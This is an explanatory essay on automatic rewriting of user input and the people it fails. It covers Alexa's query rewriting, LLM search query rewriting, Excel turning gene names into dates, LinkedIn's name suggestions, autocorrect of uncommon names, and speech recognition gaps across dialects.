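The 2/3 means that a third of sessions starting from A ended before the user reached the album, not that a third of people would still fail after the rewrite. Those people wanted the album too in this example, but in real logs, people who give up may have wanted something else, and they leave no later request to show what it was. The system learns mainly from people who keep trying until something works.

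Three sessions would be far too few in practice, and Amazon required more customers and interactions before it trusted the probabilities. It repeated the calculation every day.

### Amazon's argument against asking

Ponnusamy and colleagues argue that a voice assistant has to replace requests seamlessly, because asking for confirmation before every rewrite would itself cause friction, their word for the frustrations of using the assistant.

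In *Deciding Whether to Ask Clarifying Questions in Large-Scale Spoken Language Understanding*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2021) studied Alexa requests that the software had flagged as ambiguous, for example because it couldn't tell "fifteen" from "fifty". They estimated that only about 23% of these requests needed a clarifying question. If Alexa has correctly interpreted a request for a 15-minute timer, the user gains nothing from being asked to confirm it.

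Almost a quarter of the ambiguous requests would go unresolved if Alexa never asked a question, but asking about the rest would be unnecessary. The need for a question varied widely with the type of ambiguity. In the test data, about 61% of requests that seemed to break off early, such as "turn on the", needed one, compared with only about 11% of those where Alexa had to choose between two actions.

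Kim and colleagues therefore trained a model to decide when to ask. They scored each approach out of 100, penalising both unnecessary and missed questions. Always asking scored about 37, and their best model scored about 67. Friction is a good reason to ask selectively, but these results don't support never asking.

Amazon's argument also leaves out disclosure. Alexa often announced what it was about to play, which let users catch a wrong song without answering a question. But the announcement didn't tell users that Alexa had changed their request, and it gave them no way to restore the original. Since the engine looked up each transcript in a stored list, repeating the same words would presumably bring the same replacement. A brief notice such as "I took that to mean…" would have taken less effort than a question. Ponnusamy and colleagues compared silent rewriting only with no rewriting.

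### What the results measured

Annotators judged 93.4% of 5,679 distinct rewrites accurate, which leaves about 375 that weren't. For comparison, Ponnusamy and colleagues trained a neural network on pairs of failed requests and successful rephrasings, but it was accurate on only 55.2% of the same requests. The network could attempt to rewrite any request, but it had no way to mark one that already worked.

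Amazon then ran a live test for more than two weeks. The defect rate, the share of interactions that failed the user by Amazon's measure, was more than 30% lower with rewriting than without it. This is a relative reduction, and the paper doesn't give the rates themselves.

Three months after the release, the researchers compared each rewrite with leaving the request alone. Rewrites that made things significantly better outnumbered those that made them significantly worse by 11.8 to 1. Amazon rounded this to 12 valid substitutions for each invalid one and called it "a trade-off worth making".

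The ratio counts distinct rewrites, however often people triggered them, so it doesn't give the share of users who were harmed. An invented example shows how different the two can be:

| | Distinct rewrites | Times Alexa used each | Total uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 118 | 100 | 11,800 |
| Significantly worse | 10 | 2,000 | 20,000 |

The ratio of 11.8 does not account for how often each rewrite was used, so harmful rewrites could have been applied to most requests or to almost none. It also leaves out every rewrite without a statistically significant effect, including those that too few people triggered for an effect to be detected.

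A rewrite that helps on average can still fail some people. Ponnusamy and colleagues include the change from "play a. b. c." to "play the alphabet song" among their examples of good rewrites. Many people who make the first request probably have a small child with them, but someone who wanted the Jackson 5's "ABC" would get the wrong song.

Under the simple rule for choosing between acting and asking, a system that is right 93.4% of the time should act without asking if a question would be more than 6.6% as bad for the user as a wrong action. Amazon's choice could easily meet that test for song requests, where a mistake does little harm, but not for messages that might go to the wrong person. The calculation is rough because 93.4% is the accuracy across distinct rewrites, and accuracy on common requests may differ.

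### When users settle for something else

The system sometimes learned incorrect rewrites from what users did after a request failed. It changed "play carter five by lil wayne" to "play carter four by lil wayne", and "play swaggy playlist" to "shuffle my songs". Ponnusamy and colleagues suggest that in cases like the first, the original request had often failed for a while, so users asked for something similar instead. In the second, users probably tried various requests until they settled for a generic one.

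The Markov chain can't distinguish customers who settle for something else from customers who correct a mistake, because both make a failed request followed by a successful one. Amazon gives the example of customers who can't get Alexa to play a song and often end up choosing the same hit.

Ponnusamy and colleagues thought that rules could catch the generic replacements fairly easily. Changed names were harder to catch because changing a name is often right. For example, the system replaced "shadow by lady gaga" with "shallow by lady gaga", which they considered a good rewrite.

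Amazon therefore added a filter that compared how often a request led to friction with and without the rewrite, and removed rewrites that did significantly worse. By 2021, this check ran every four hours (Ponnusamy, Roshan Ghias and colleagues, *Feedback-based self-learning in large-scale conversational AI agents*, 2021).

The filter leaves a bad rewrite in place until there is enough evidence against it. Suppose a request fails 20% of the time on its own and 30% with a rewrite. At the strict significance level Amazon used, the filter would need roughly 200 requests with the rewrite and 200 without to have an even chance of catching the problem. A popular request could reach that number within minutes, but a rare one might never do so.

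### How rewrites distort the data they learn from

Once Alexa starts rewriting requests, its logs no longer show how well the original requests would have worked without rewriting. *Self-Aware Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI* (Ponnusamy, Mathialagan and colleagues, 2022) describes two errors that result from this.

A voice assistant that learns rewrites from its logs can drop a rewrite because it works. Suppose Alexa often mishears "play team" as "play theme", and people rephrase until they get the song "Team" by Lorde. The system learns to replace "play theme" with "play team by lorde", so people get the song at once and stop rephrasing. If the system ignores its own rewrite when it next learns from the logs, it counts these requests as successes for "play theme" and drops the rewrite. The failures then return, and the system learns the same rewrite again.

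Including every rewrite in the record of what the user did can make a good request look defective. For example, "play la da dee" might work until the system starts changing it to "play lady". Users then get the wrong song and have to make a more specific request, such as "play la da dee by cody simpson". If the record shows the user moving from "la da dee" to "lady" and then to another attempt, the original request seems to have failed. The system may recover from this slowly or not at all.

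The 2022 system chooses between these two records according to how well each rewrite works. It estimates α, the probability that the request does better with the rewrite than without it. It also measures ρ, how closely the user's next request resembles the rewrite in spelling and sound, from 0 to 1. A close resemblance suggests that the user is still trying to correct Alexa. The weight on ignoring the rewrite is then

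1 − α^(1 + ρ)

If ρ is 0.5, a rewrite with a 90% chance of being an improvement gets a weight of about 0.15, so the system mostly keeps it in the record. If the chance is 20%, the weight is about 0.91, so the system mostly treats the user's next request as if it had followed the original directly. The failure of "play lady" then counts much less against "play la da dee". The researchers call this system "self-aware" only in the sense that it can distinguish users' requests from its own rewrites.

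On annotated data, the corrected system scored 27% higher than the older one on a measure that combines how many good rewrites a system finds with how few bad ones it chooses. When the researchers kept retraining both systems on new feedback, the corrected one improved and the older one got worse.

Amazon then tested the new system for almost six weeks in six languages. Compared with the old rewriting system, it reduced defects by between 23% in German and 31% in French, with a 26% reduction in English. The old system had changed the English request "play tokyo take out" to "play tokyo takedown", while the new one found "Towkyo Takeout" by the composer Michael Giacchino. Some of the live improvement may have come from another change, which let the system learn from longer conversations by condensing them into a single request. The 27% improvement didn't depend on that change, because both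 systems in that comparison had it.

The correction still needs a lot of data. Ponnusamy and colleagues acknowledge that for rare or highly personal requests, the system tends to follow the largest group of users. If a widely used rewrite suddenly stops working, the system also needs a lot of negative feedback to outweigh the rewrite's earlier success. Many people could have a bad experience in the meantime, so Amazon relied on separate checks that ran more often.

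### What the absence of complaint can establish

Amazon's original paper defines success as the absence of failure. Amazon's public account also mentions a more positive sign, which is that the user lets a song play for a substantial time. In both accounts, the system infers satisfaction from what people do instead of asking them.

Rephrasing is a noisy signal of error for voice assistants, as it is for search engines. Sano, Kaji and Sassano (2017), in *Predicting Causes of Reformulation in Intelligent Assistants*, examined 1,000 pairs of similar requests from a commercial assistant in Japan. In 38.7% of the pairs, the assistant had made no error, such as when someone asks for today's weather and then tomorrow's. They also concluded that people tend to give up instead of rephrasing when they learn that an assistant doesn't support an action.

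Alexa's method partly deals with these problems. It combines so many sessions that a few people asking about tomorrow's weather after today's won't make the first request look like a mistake. It also counts a session as a failure when Alexa says it can't help and the user leaves.

Wrong responses that seem reasonable are harder to catch. Suppose someone asks for a 15-minute timer and Alexa sets one for 50 minutes. They may not notice until dinner burns, long after the 45-second limit for connecting two requests. If they don't object within that limit, the session counts as a success.

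The live tests are good evidence that rewriting reduced visible failures, since Amazon used the same measure with and without it. But they have a similar weakness, because a rewrite can also turn a visible failure into one that nobody reports. When Alexa can't find "Carter Five" and apologizes, the apology counts as a defect. If it plays "Carter Four" instead and the listener puts up with it, no defect is recorded, even though the listener didn't get the album they asked for.

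A person's own history provides better evidence. In *Personalized Query Rewriting in Conversational AI Agents*, Roshan-Ghias, Mathialagan and colleagues (2020) studied requests to control home devices. If Alexa hears "launch room on" from someone who has never successfully referred to a launch room but often turns on the laundry room, "laundry room on" is a sensible guess. Their best model could make 42% of the possible rewrites, with nine in ten of its rewrites matching the user's own rephrasing. A model without access to users' histories couldn't reach that accuracy. But a request still counted as successful if Alexa carried it out and the user didn't follow it up within a set time.

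Confirmation questions would supply some of the missing evidence. Kim and colleagues point out that a user's answer shows whether Alexa's first choice was right. Even a small random sample of these questions would have helped, with little added friction.

### What Alexa+ confirms

Amazon (2025) introduced Alexa+, a version of Alexa that uses generative AI. Amazon doesn't appear to have said whether Alexa+ still uses the older system for rewriting requests.

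Notebookcheck found that Alexa+ asks for clarification where the old version would have said it didn't catch the request. It also infers more than the old version did. When a Consumer Reports reviewer said the bathroom was damp, Alexa+ turned on the exhaust fan. A running fan is easy to notice and turn off, so asking first would probably be more trouble than an occasional mistake.

Alexa+ can guess which song a user wants and learn from a correction. Amazon's *Conversations with Alexa+* says that if Alexa+ plays the wrong "Hello", users need to correct it only once, and it will remember whether they meant the song by Adele or the one by Lionel Richie. The correction adjusts the guess for that user, but only if they notice the mistake and say so. The page doesn't describe any notice that Alexa+ has reworded a request.

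Users can ask for an explanation afterwards. In 2019, Alexa gained the command "tell me what you heard", which reads back the latest request (Digital Trends, *Amazon makes Alexa more transparent with ‘Tell me what you heard’ feature*). Amazon's *Ask Alexa to Tell You Why Something Just Happened* explains that users can also say "Why did you do that?" Because Alexa gives these explanations only on request, they help only people who already suspect that something went wrong.

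Amazon is much stricter when a request involves a commitment. Its *Functional Requirements*, updated in July 2026, covers add-ons, which connect Alexa+ to services such as hotel booking. If a hotel name matches two branches, the add-on must ask which one the customer means. It must get explicit confirmation before a payment, cancellation or deletion. On a device without a screen, it must also read back the key details and wait for a "yes" before any commitment. In a sample conversation in Amazon's *Design Guide*, Alexa describes a $479-a-night suite in Las Vegas and asks whether that is the one the customer wants to book.

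Here Amazon accepts the friction it tried to avoid in 2019, because booking the wrong hotel is far worse for the customer than playing the wrong song. But these requirements are for add-ons, and they don't show how reliably Alexa+ confirms its guesses in practice. Amazon's examples of high-consequence actions also leave out sending a message, which is hard to undo.

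## Users with rare intentions

A search engine's query rewriting, like Alexa's, can improve results on average but worsen them for people who want something unusual. Researchers can measure these losses with test collections, which record the pages that answer each query.

Abe and colleagues used seven such collections to study rewriting by language models. In four of them, they separated the queries the model could answer from those it couldn't by having it answer each one. Natural Questions and TriviaQA contain questions with short factual answers, so the model's answer had to match the recorded one exactly. MS MARCO, which consists of web searches, and BioASQ, which covers biomedicine, have longer answers. For these, GPT-4 Turbo judged the responses, and partly correct ones counted as correct.

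The researchers then ran each query with and without rewriting. One of their search systems, BM25, ranks pages by the words they share with the query. Another, Contriever, uses a neural network to convert queries and pages into lists of numbers and looks for pages whose lists are close to the query's. The table shows the effect of having Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, write a hypothetical answer to each query. Scores run from 0 to 100 and are higher when relevant pages appear near the top of the first ten results.

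| Collection and search system | Unfamiliar queries: original score | Change | Familiar queries: original score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO, BM25 | 27.2 | −1.1 | 20.1 | +4.0 |
| MS MARCO, Contriever | 44.1 | −14.1 | 38.6 | −8.2 |
| Natural Questions, Contriever | 41.7 | −2.3 | 39.8 | +2.5 |
| BioASQ, Contriever | 46.4 | −10.0 | 32.5 | −1.9 |

If the two groups in the first row were the same size, the average score would rise by 1.4 points, and the average alone would not show that results for unfamiliar queries had got worse. With Contriever, scores fell for both groups of MS MARCO queries. The unfamiliar queries started from a higher score, so they could lose more points, but they also lost a larger share of their score, 32% compared with 21%.

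With BM25, however, unfamiliar biomedical queries gained slightly more than familiar ones. Paraphrasing also lowered scores less than writing a hypothetical answer did. On unfamiliar MS MARCO queries, it left BM25's score unchanged and lowered Contriever's by 7.1 points, about half the drop from a hypothetical answer.

### Popular and rare readings of the same query

A query can be unfamiliar to a small model even if many people search for it, so Abe and colleagues also tested popularity directly. They used AmbigDocs, a collection of questions about names shared by several Wikipedia subjects. For questions with at least four possible subjects, they ranked the subjects by page views and scored the search separately for each, counting only pages about that subject as relevant.

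Rewriting queries helped less as their subjects became rarer, and only paraphrasing combined with BM25 beat the original query at every level of popularity.

In another collection, of web searches from 2009 to 2012, the first page of results improved while relevant pages were lost further down. When the model added keywords to the more ambiguous queries, BM25's score for the first ten results rose by 11.3 points, but the share of all relevant pages that appeared in the first 100 results fell by 17.4 points, from 58.8% to 41.4%. For the less ambiguous queries, that share fell by only 4.6 points. Abe and colleagues attribute the loss to the rewrites narrowing the search to one reading. Someone with a different reading in mind might have found their page by scrolling through the original results, but can't find it in the new ones.

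The third collection of ambiguous questions showed no clear pattern. Most of its questions were ambiguous about something like the date or the type of answer, rather than which person or thing the user meant, so the same pages may have been relevant to several interpretations of a question.

Abe and colleagues tested only Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, both now old. Newer models have broader knowledge, so fewer queries will be unfamiliar to them. But familiarity with both CNN and CCN isn't enough to determine which one a stranger wants.

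Later studies confirm that rewriting can do harm, but they are more about the quality of the search system than about rare readings. In *Benchmarking Information Retrieval Models on Complex Retrieval Tasks* (2025), rewriting consistently worsened the best search model's results but improved those of weaker models. *Not All Queries Need Rewriting* (2026) reports a 9.0% drop in performance on one collection, where the queries already suited the search system, and a 5.1% improvement on another, where rewriting replaced loose wording with standard terms. The drop occurred with rewriting models from two developers, though both models were small.

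That study also tried a simple filter to decide which queries to rewrite. The filter avoided the worst losses but did not reliably beat leaving every query unchanged. Even a perfect filter would have added only about three percentage points. Such studies are hard to compare because, as *A Reproducibility Study of LLM-Based Query Reformulation* (2026) points out, they rarely use the same language model, settings and search system.

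### Counting losses more heavily than gains

Researchers can make an evaluation more sensitive to these losses by giving them extra weight. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of shared tests run by the US standards agency NIST, did this in 2013. Collins-Thompson, Bennett and colleagues (2014), in *TREC 2013 Web Track Overview*, explain that techniques such as automatic query rewriting improve results on average but can also make a search worse than if the engine had done nothing. They scored each system with this formula:

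U_RISK = (1/N) × [sum of gains − (α + 1) × sum of losses]

N is the number of queries. A gain or loss is the difference between the system's score and a baseline's score on the same query, with losses entered as positive numbers. The parameter α sets how much extra weight losses get. At α = 0, the formula gives the ordinary average change, and at α = 1, a loss counts twice as much as a gain of the same size.

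Here is an invented example with three queries, in which the baseline is the literal request:

| Query | Literal request | After rewriting | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "aiprt parking" | 0.40 | 0.80 | +0.40 |
| "jewelery shops" | 0.60 | 0.80 | +0.20 |
| "CCN", from someone who wants CCN | 0.80 | 0.35 | −0.45 |

The gains add up to 0.60 and the only loss is 0.45. At α = 0, the score is (0.60 − 0.45) / 3 = 0.05, so rewriting looks worthwhile. At α = 1, the score is (0.60 − 0.90) / 3 = −0.10, so the engine would do better to leave all three queries alone. The score changes sign at α = 1/3.

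Choosing α means deciding how much worse a wrong action is than a missed chance to help. If every gain and loss is the same size, a system with α = 3 breaks even when it improves 80% of the queries it changes. Horvitz's rule gives the same threshold when a wrong action does four times as much harm as a right one does good.

In NIST's *Web Track results* for the University of Waterloo, a query-expansion run improved one measure, the precision of the first 20 results across different readings of a query, by an average of 0.0026. With losses weighted more heavily, the score fell to −0.0522 at α = 1 and −0.2715 at α = 5. These scores imply average gains of about 0.057 per query and average losses of about 0.055, which almost cancelled out. On NIST's other measures, the run was worse than the baseline even at α = 0.

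TREC's baseline also expanded the queries, using words from the top ten results, so the official scores compare one kind of rewriting with another. A company that wants to know whether rewriting harms its users should use the literal request as the baseline, as in the example above.

The formula also can't count losses that the test collection leaves out. The TREC organisers chose readings for ambiguous queries roughly by popularity and limited "strange and unusual interpretations". That made sense for a test of general web search, but a system could fail everyone with an unusual reading and lose no points. A test can detect the harm to people who want CCN only if it includes CCN.

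### When the literal request finds almost nothing

Leaving rare queries unchanged can also fail the people who type them. *Large Language Model based Long-tail Query Rewriting in Taobao Search* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a shopper on Taobao, a large Chinese shopping site, who searches for a "self-building blind box". A blind box is a sealed package with a surprise inside. Sellers usually write "DIY" instead of "self-building", so a search for the shopper's exact words misses most of the products.

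Rewriting a request is easy to justify when the literal version finds almost nothing, because a wrong guess then takes little away from the user. If a right guess is worth 1 and a wrong one is worth −0.1, Horvitz's rule is to act when the guess is more than 9% likely to be right.

Popularity is good evidence of what the blind-box shopper wants, because that shopper has a common goal and describes it in an unusual way. It is misleading evidence about the person who types "CCN" and means it, because that person's goal is uncommon, though described in the normal way.

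Taobao's system partly separates the two cases by preparing rewrites only for queries where less than 70% of the products found are relevant. It also searches with both the original query and the rewrite, and merges the products before ranking them.

Taobao's older rewriter could choose only from queries that other people had already typed, which favoured popular ones. For the new rewriter, Peng and colleagues trained a language model to write its own queries. They ran several candidate rewrites of each query through an offline copy of the search system and trained the model to prefer those that returned better products.

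In a 14-day live test, the number of purchases rose by 0.34% across all searches compared with the older rewriter. It rose by 2.52% for rewritten long-tail queries and by 5.90% for rewritten queries that had returned few products. The overall average understated the benefit to people with unusual queries.

But the new rewrites also brought in many irrelevant products. In offline tests on the queries with the poorest results, only 2.4% of the products found by one version's rewrites were relevant to the original query, down from 10.0% with the older system. That version found more good products in total, so Taobao depends on its ranking system to move them to the top. Purchases also include cases where someone settled for something else, as does Alexa's measure of success.

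### How Excel turned genes into dates

Microsoft Excel converts text that looks like a date into a date. *Reproducible Data Analysis With R in Laboratory Hematology* describes this as inferring intent from the habits of business and finance, for which developers originally designed spreadsheets. Most people who type "MARCH1" into a spreadsheet probably want 1 March, but a geneticist may want the gene MARCH1.

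Zeeberg, Riss and colleagues reported the problem in *Mistaken Identifiers* (2004), after their software kept rejecting gene names as unknown. Excel had turned DEC1, a tumour suppressor gene, into "1-DEC". At least 30 gene names were vulnerable to this kind of change. Excel also read more than 2,000 laboratory identifiers as very large numbers, so that "2310009E13" became "2.31E+13". Users couldn't recover the original text from the converted cell. The errors had even reached LocusLink, a carefully curated public database of genes.

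Zeeberg and colleagues hoped Microsoft would stop making these conversions by default. They also published workarounds, such as formatting a column as text before pasting in the data, but researchers had to remember to do this every time.

Twelve years later, *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature* (Ziemann, Eren and El-Osta, 2016) examined papers published in 18 journals between 2005 and 2015. Of the 3,597 papers that came with gene lists in Excel files, 704 (19.6%) contained converted names. The rate was 13.8% in the journal that published the 2004 warning.

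The 2016 paper attracted a lot of attention, so its lead author and others repeated the exercise to see whether researchers had become more careful. In *Gene name errors*, Abeysooriya, Soria and colleagues (2021) found errors in 3,436 of 11,117 papers from 2014 to 2020, or 30.9%. This rate is higher than the earlier one partly because they searched more journals and detected an additional type of error. The yearly rate stayed between 28% and 33%, with no sign of a decline after 2016.

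These were experts working with their own data, and many would have recognised "1-Mar" as a mistake if they had seen it. But Excel did not flag the change, and the affected files in the 2016 study contained an average of only about 24 converted names, in lists that can run to thousands of rows. Whether Excel converted some names also depended on the computer's language. AGO2 could become 2 August in Italian or Spanish, and TAMM41 apparently became a date in January because the Finnish word for January is "tammikuu".

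The person who needed the missing gene often wasn't the one who made the file, because scientists reuse each other's published lists. In 166 of the 987 affected files from the 2016 study, they had no other information from which to work out the original names. A gene that has become a date can drop out of later analyses unnoticed, though some researchers have argued that the errors rarely matter to a paper's conclusions.

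The committee that names human genes concluded that advising people to change their Excel settings would not solve the problem, so it eventually changed the names instead (Tweedie, Braschi and colleagues, 2020, *Genenames.org*). MARCH1 became MARCHF1, the SEPT genes became SEPTIN genes, and DEC1 became DELEC1. The committee renamed 27 genes in all, according to *The importance of being the HGNC* (Bruford, Braschi and colleagues, 2022). It normally avoids such changes, because a new name for a gene linked to a disease can cause confusion and even lead to a wrong diagnosis.

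Renaming genes didn't fix old files or protect gene names in other species. Abeysooriya and colleagues counted 1,544 vulnerable names across animals, plants, fungi and single-celled organisms. *Gene Updater*, which describes a tool for repairing the errors, reports that 28 of 81 files with gene symbols published in June 2022 still contained dates. The sample is small, but the 35% rate doesn't suggest improvement.

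In October 2023, 19 years after the first report, Microsoft widely released a setting that turns off the conversions (MyBroadband's *Microsoft adds Excel setting to fix scientific data mess-up*). Microsoft product manager Fifadra explained in *Control data conversions in Excel for Windows and Mac* that users can also choose to see a warning before Excel converts numbers in certain text files, and can then open the file without the conversion.

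Excel still converts data by default, according to Microsoft's *Set automatic data conversions*, so the option to turn conversion off mainly helps people who already know about the problem. Even with date conversion turned off, "JAN-1" may still become a date, although "JAN1" stays as text.

The same error can affect any field that uses codes. In *Prevalence and Patterns of Self-Reported Proton Pump Inhibitor Use*, a survey of hospital outpatients in Turkey, staff entered several answers in one cell, separated by full stops. The spreadsheet turned "1.3.4" into 1 March 2004. The researchers noticed and worked out the original codes for all 11 affected cells. They were able to confirm the codes because they had kept the paper questionnaires with the literal answers.

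### Personal history as a partial remedy

A system that has a user's history can rely less on what other users usually want. If a geneticist has restored MARCH1 several times, a program could learn to leave gene names alone in that person's files. The Alexa model that corrected "launch room" to "laundry room" used each household's past requests in this way.

A user's history can also mislead a system about a familiar device. Roshan-Ghias and colleagues describe a user whose history contains only "turn on bedroom" and who now wants the bedroom turned off. One of their models could only pick a whole request from the history, so it might turn the bedroom on. Their best model could combine "turn off" from the new request with "bedroom" from the history, and it was five times less likely to choose the wrong action.

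New goals are harder because the system has no record of them. Alexa treats "launch room" as a likely error because no earlier request with that name has succeeded, but the same is true of every new device the first time someone uses it. If the owner has just named a room "launch room", the rewrite turns on the laundry room instead, and the new name still has no successful request on record.

If someone has often searched for CNN and never for CCN, a system that relies only on this history gives CCN a prior of 0 and will never infer that they want CCN. The system can avoid this by reserving some probability for new goals. Suppose it gives CCN a prior of 0.5% and CNN 99.5%, and people who want CNN type "CCN" 0.1% of the time. If this person types "CCN", the probability that they want CCN is then about 83%. With a prior of 0.005%, it would be only about 5%. The person's history doesn't determine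 which prior is right, since they have never wanted CCN before.

The system can sometimes get better evidence by checking whether the literal request works. In Roshan-Ghias and colleagues' design, Alexa processes both the original words and the rewrite before choosing between them. For home devices, it could look for a "launch room" in the user's device list and keep the original request if it finds one.

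## Users with uncommon names or dialects

People with uncommon names or dialects can encounter the same wrong guess from software every day. It also happens on other people's devices, where they can't override it, when someone searches for them, writes to them or transcribes what they say.

### When LinkedIn suggested men's names

In 2016, people who searched LinkedIn for "Stephanie Williams" saw a prompt suggesting "Stephen Williams". Day (2016), in *How LinkedIn's search engine may reflect a gender bias*, reported the same pattern for at least a dozen of the most common women's names in the United States. LinkedIn suggested "Andrew Jones" for "Andrea Jones", Daniel for Danielle, and Alex for Alexa. It did not suggest a woman's name for any of the 100 most common men's names.

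LinkedIn denied any bias. In the BBC's *LinkedIn denies gender bias claim over site search*, a spokeswoman said the algorithm relied on how often words appeared in past searches and member profiles. Stephanie is not a rare name, but Stephen was more common. Quartz's *LinkedIn’s search algorithm apparently favored men until this week* reported about 2,500 results for Stephanie Williams and 7,200 for Stephen Williams.

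That difference in popularity doesn't justify the suggestion. Typing "Stephanie" for "Stephen" takes one wrong letter and two extra ones, so few people make that mistake. Suppose 1% of the people looking for Stephen did, and the number of searches for each name matched the number of profiles. For every 2,500 people who typed "Stephanie Williams" and meant it, 72 others would have meant Stephen, so the suggestion would be right less than 3% of the time. With the tradeoff assumed in the CNN example, a suggestion was worth making only if it would be right more than 4% of the time.

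The prompt was at most a minor inconvenience to the person searching, who still got the results for Stephanie and could ignore it. It could do more harm to the women whose names triggered it. It implied to recruiters and clients that a woman's name was probably a mistake for a man's, and anyone who clicked on it ended up searching for somebody else. The woman never saw the prompt, so she couldn't object. Neither Day nor the BBC reports how often people clicked.

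Someone checking these suggestions one at a time could easily have missed the bias, because Daniel does look like Danielle. It became obvious only when Day ran the searches in both directions, a simple test for any company to repeat.

LinkedIn changed the algorithm that September so that it recognised people's names and stopped proposing alternatives of either gender. People who misspell a name presumably get less help as a result.

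### The "I Am Not a Typo" campaign

Phones often change Cathal Wogan's first name to "Cathedral" or "Catholic", he said in The Star's *'I Am Not A Typo'* (2024). He represents the British campaign I Am Not A Typo, which began in March 2024 with an open letter asking technology companies to fix their dictionaries.

The campaign checked first names given to at least three babies in England and Wales in 2021 against Microsoft's UK English dictionary. Microsoft's software flagged 5,492 of the 13,532 names, or 41%, as possible typos, according to Creative Moment's *'I Am Not A Typo' calls for tech giants to correct autocorrect*. Many of the flagged names were African, Asian or Eastern European, but some were popular Scottish, Welsh and Irish names. The software also flagged Ottilie, a name given to 430 girls in 2021.

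This figure counts every name equally, however many children have it. The share of children with a flagged name was probably lower, because the most popular names are more likely to be in a dictionary. The official birth data also leaves out accents, according to The Irish Times' *Popular Irish names deemed typos by ‘harmful’ autocorrect filters* (2024). The campaign therefore tested "Oisin", which doesn't show whether Microsoft accepted the Irish spelling, "Oisín".

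The campaign emphasized that Microsoft's dictionary rejected Esmae, the name of 2,328 girls born between 2017 and 2021, but accepted Nigel, the name of only 36 boys. The comparison is a little unfair to Microsoft, since Britain has many older Nigels and people write about adults too. But it does show that a dictionary can fail to keep up with the names people use.

A campaign survey reported in BetaNews' *Don't let your child become a victim of autocorrect* found that 41% of British adults had seen software change or flag their name. Of those, 61% felt negatively about it. The survey doesn't show how often names were actually changed, because it counts autocorrection, which replaces a name, together with red underlining, which leaves the name as it is.

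Microsoft had already worked with another group, Elimin8Hate, which collected Asian names that software often flags. Jayaraman (2024) wrote in *Microsoft's commitment to global inclusion in action* that Microsoft's spell checker already recognised three in four of these names and that the company had added the rest. The British campaign took longer to succeed. In December 2025, Microsoft agreed to change the UK dictionaries, according to the campaign's award entry, Purpose Awards' *I Am Not A Typo*.

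Microsoft then added hundreds of names and made its software better at recognising likely names that aren't on any list. When the campaign repeated its test with newer birth data, the software flagged 2% of the names (Creative Moment's *I Am Not A Typo campaign prompts Microsoft to update English (UK)*).

Recognising unlisted names may matter more in the long run than adding names, because a list of babies' first names leaves out surnames and the names of many people who moved to Britain as adults. The improvement is to Microsoft's desktop software, so phones may still change "Cathal" to "Cathedral".

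### How AI systems alter names

Speech recognition software has to choose a spelling for each name it hears, and several may fit, whereas software that receives a typed name can leave it unchanged. Language Log's *Name-transcription slop* (December 2025) compared YouTube's automatic captions for a radio programme with the credits on the programme's website. The captions changed Candice Wang to "Candace Wong" and Micah Loewinger to "Michael Owinger", but spelled Molly Rosen correctly. How common a name is doesn't explain every error, since Brooke Gladstone became "Broo Gladstone".

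*Sorry, I Didn't Catch That* (Zhou, Bartelds and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test, in which 78 people in the United States said "I'm on" followed by each of 29 San Francisco street names. Fifteen speech models from OpenAI, Deepgram, Google and Microsoft transcribed the recordings and got 44% of the names wrong, even though any spelling that sounded right counted as correct.

Accuracy was 64% for people whose only primary language was English and 46% for everyone else. The 64% figure comes from just 19 people, so the size of the gap is uncertain. All the participants spoke English, and the researchers checked that each participant had pronounced the names recognisably.

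Speech recognition companies usually report a word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. This rate can hide trouble with names, even when the name is the only word the listener needs, as "Font" is for a taxi driver who hears "I'm on Font". The largest version of OpenAI's Whisper had a word error rate of 14% in this test but got 27% of the street names wrong.

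Telling the models to expect an address hardly helped. They wrote down a street more often, but it still wasn't the right one. Giving them the full list of 29 streets raised average accuracy to only 76%.

Zhou and colleagues then searched Google Maps for the transcripts from a smaller version of Whisper. The map service corrected some mistakes, such as "Alemony" for Alemany. In 9% of cases, it found no location, so a taxi company would at least know to ask again. In nearly all the others, it returned a place within 20 miles. Those places averaged 1.26 miles from the right one for the English-only group and 2.4 miles for the other participants. A wrong name that matches a real street is worse than gibberish because nobody has a reason to question it.

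Language models can also struggle with unfamiliar names in writing. *Cleaning or Recalling?* (2026) tested models on repairing damaged entries in a table of hospitals. On the columns that identify each hospital, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.88 out of 1 with the real names, but only 0.16 when the researchers replaced those names with made-up syllables. The model had apparently been remembering hospitals rather than working out the names from the table.

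The model was much better at noticing damage to the made-up names, scoring 0.73. A model in that position should point out the odd name and leave it unchanged, since it has little basis for choosing a replacement. Because the names in this test really were damaged, the scores don't show how often a model "repairs" an unusual name that was already correct.

*Towards English* (2026) tested how a model translated legal texts from English into Mizo, a language of north-east India. The texts contained 842 mentions of names, places, dates and similar details that the model should have copied exactly. It copied 96.7% of them, altered 15 and left out 13. Some of the changes look like helpful editing, such as replacing the court's "Criminal Procedure Code, 1973" with the law's official title. Others could mislead a reader, such as changing "District Councils" to "District Council", which may be a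 different body.

A judgment can contain dozens of names. At 96.7% accuracy, a judgment with 30 names would have almost a two in three chance of containing at least one mistake if the errors were independent.

### Speech recognition and dialect

In 2020, Koenecke and co-authors tested speech recognition from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with Black and white Americans. The word error rate averaged 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The gap was just as large when people from both groups said identical phrases, so the researchers attributed it to how the systems handled sound rather than to vocabulary or grammar. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares AI incidents with company disclosures, lists this gap among the risks that the companies disclosed neither before nor after the incident.

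Error rates have since fallen a great deal, but the gap remains. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, tested nine freely available models on about 26,000 recordings of Americans reading the same set of sentences. Black speakers had the highest error rate of any ethnic group with all nine. Two of the models show why it is hard to say which is fairest:

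| Model | Black speakers | White speakers | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 8.45% | 2.79% | 5.66 points | 3.0 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 10.25% | 9.42% | 0.83 points | 1.1 |

Whisper's error rates differ less between the two groups, but Qwen makes fewer mistakes for both, so a Black user would do better with Qwen. Ginjala and colleagues therefore recommend publishing each group's error rate along with a measure of the gap.

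Because everyone read the same sentences, the test measures pronunciation and leaves out dialect words and grammar. People may also read aloud in a more standard way than they talk, so the gap in ordinary conversation could be larger.

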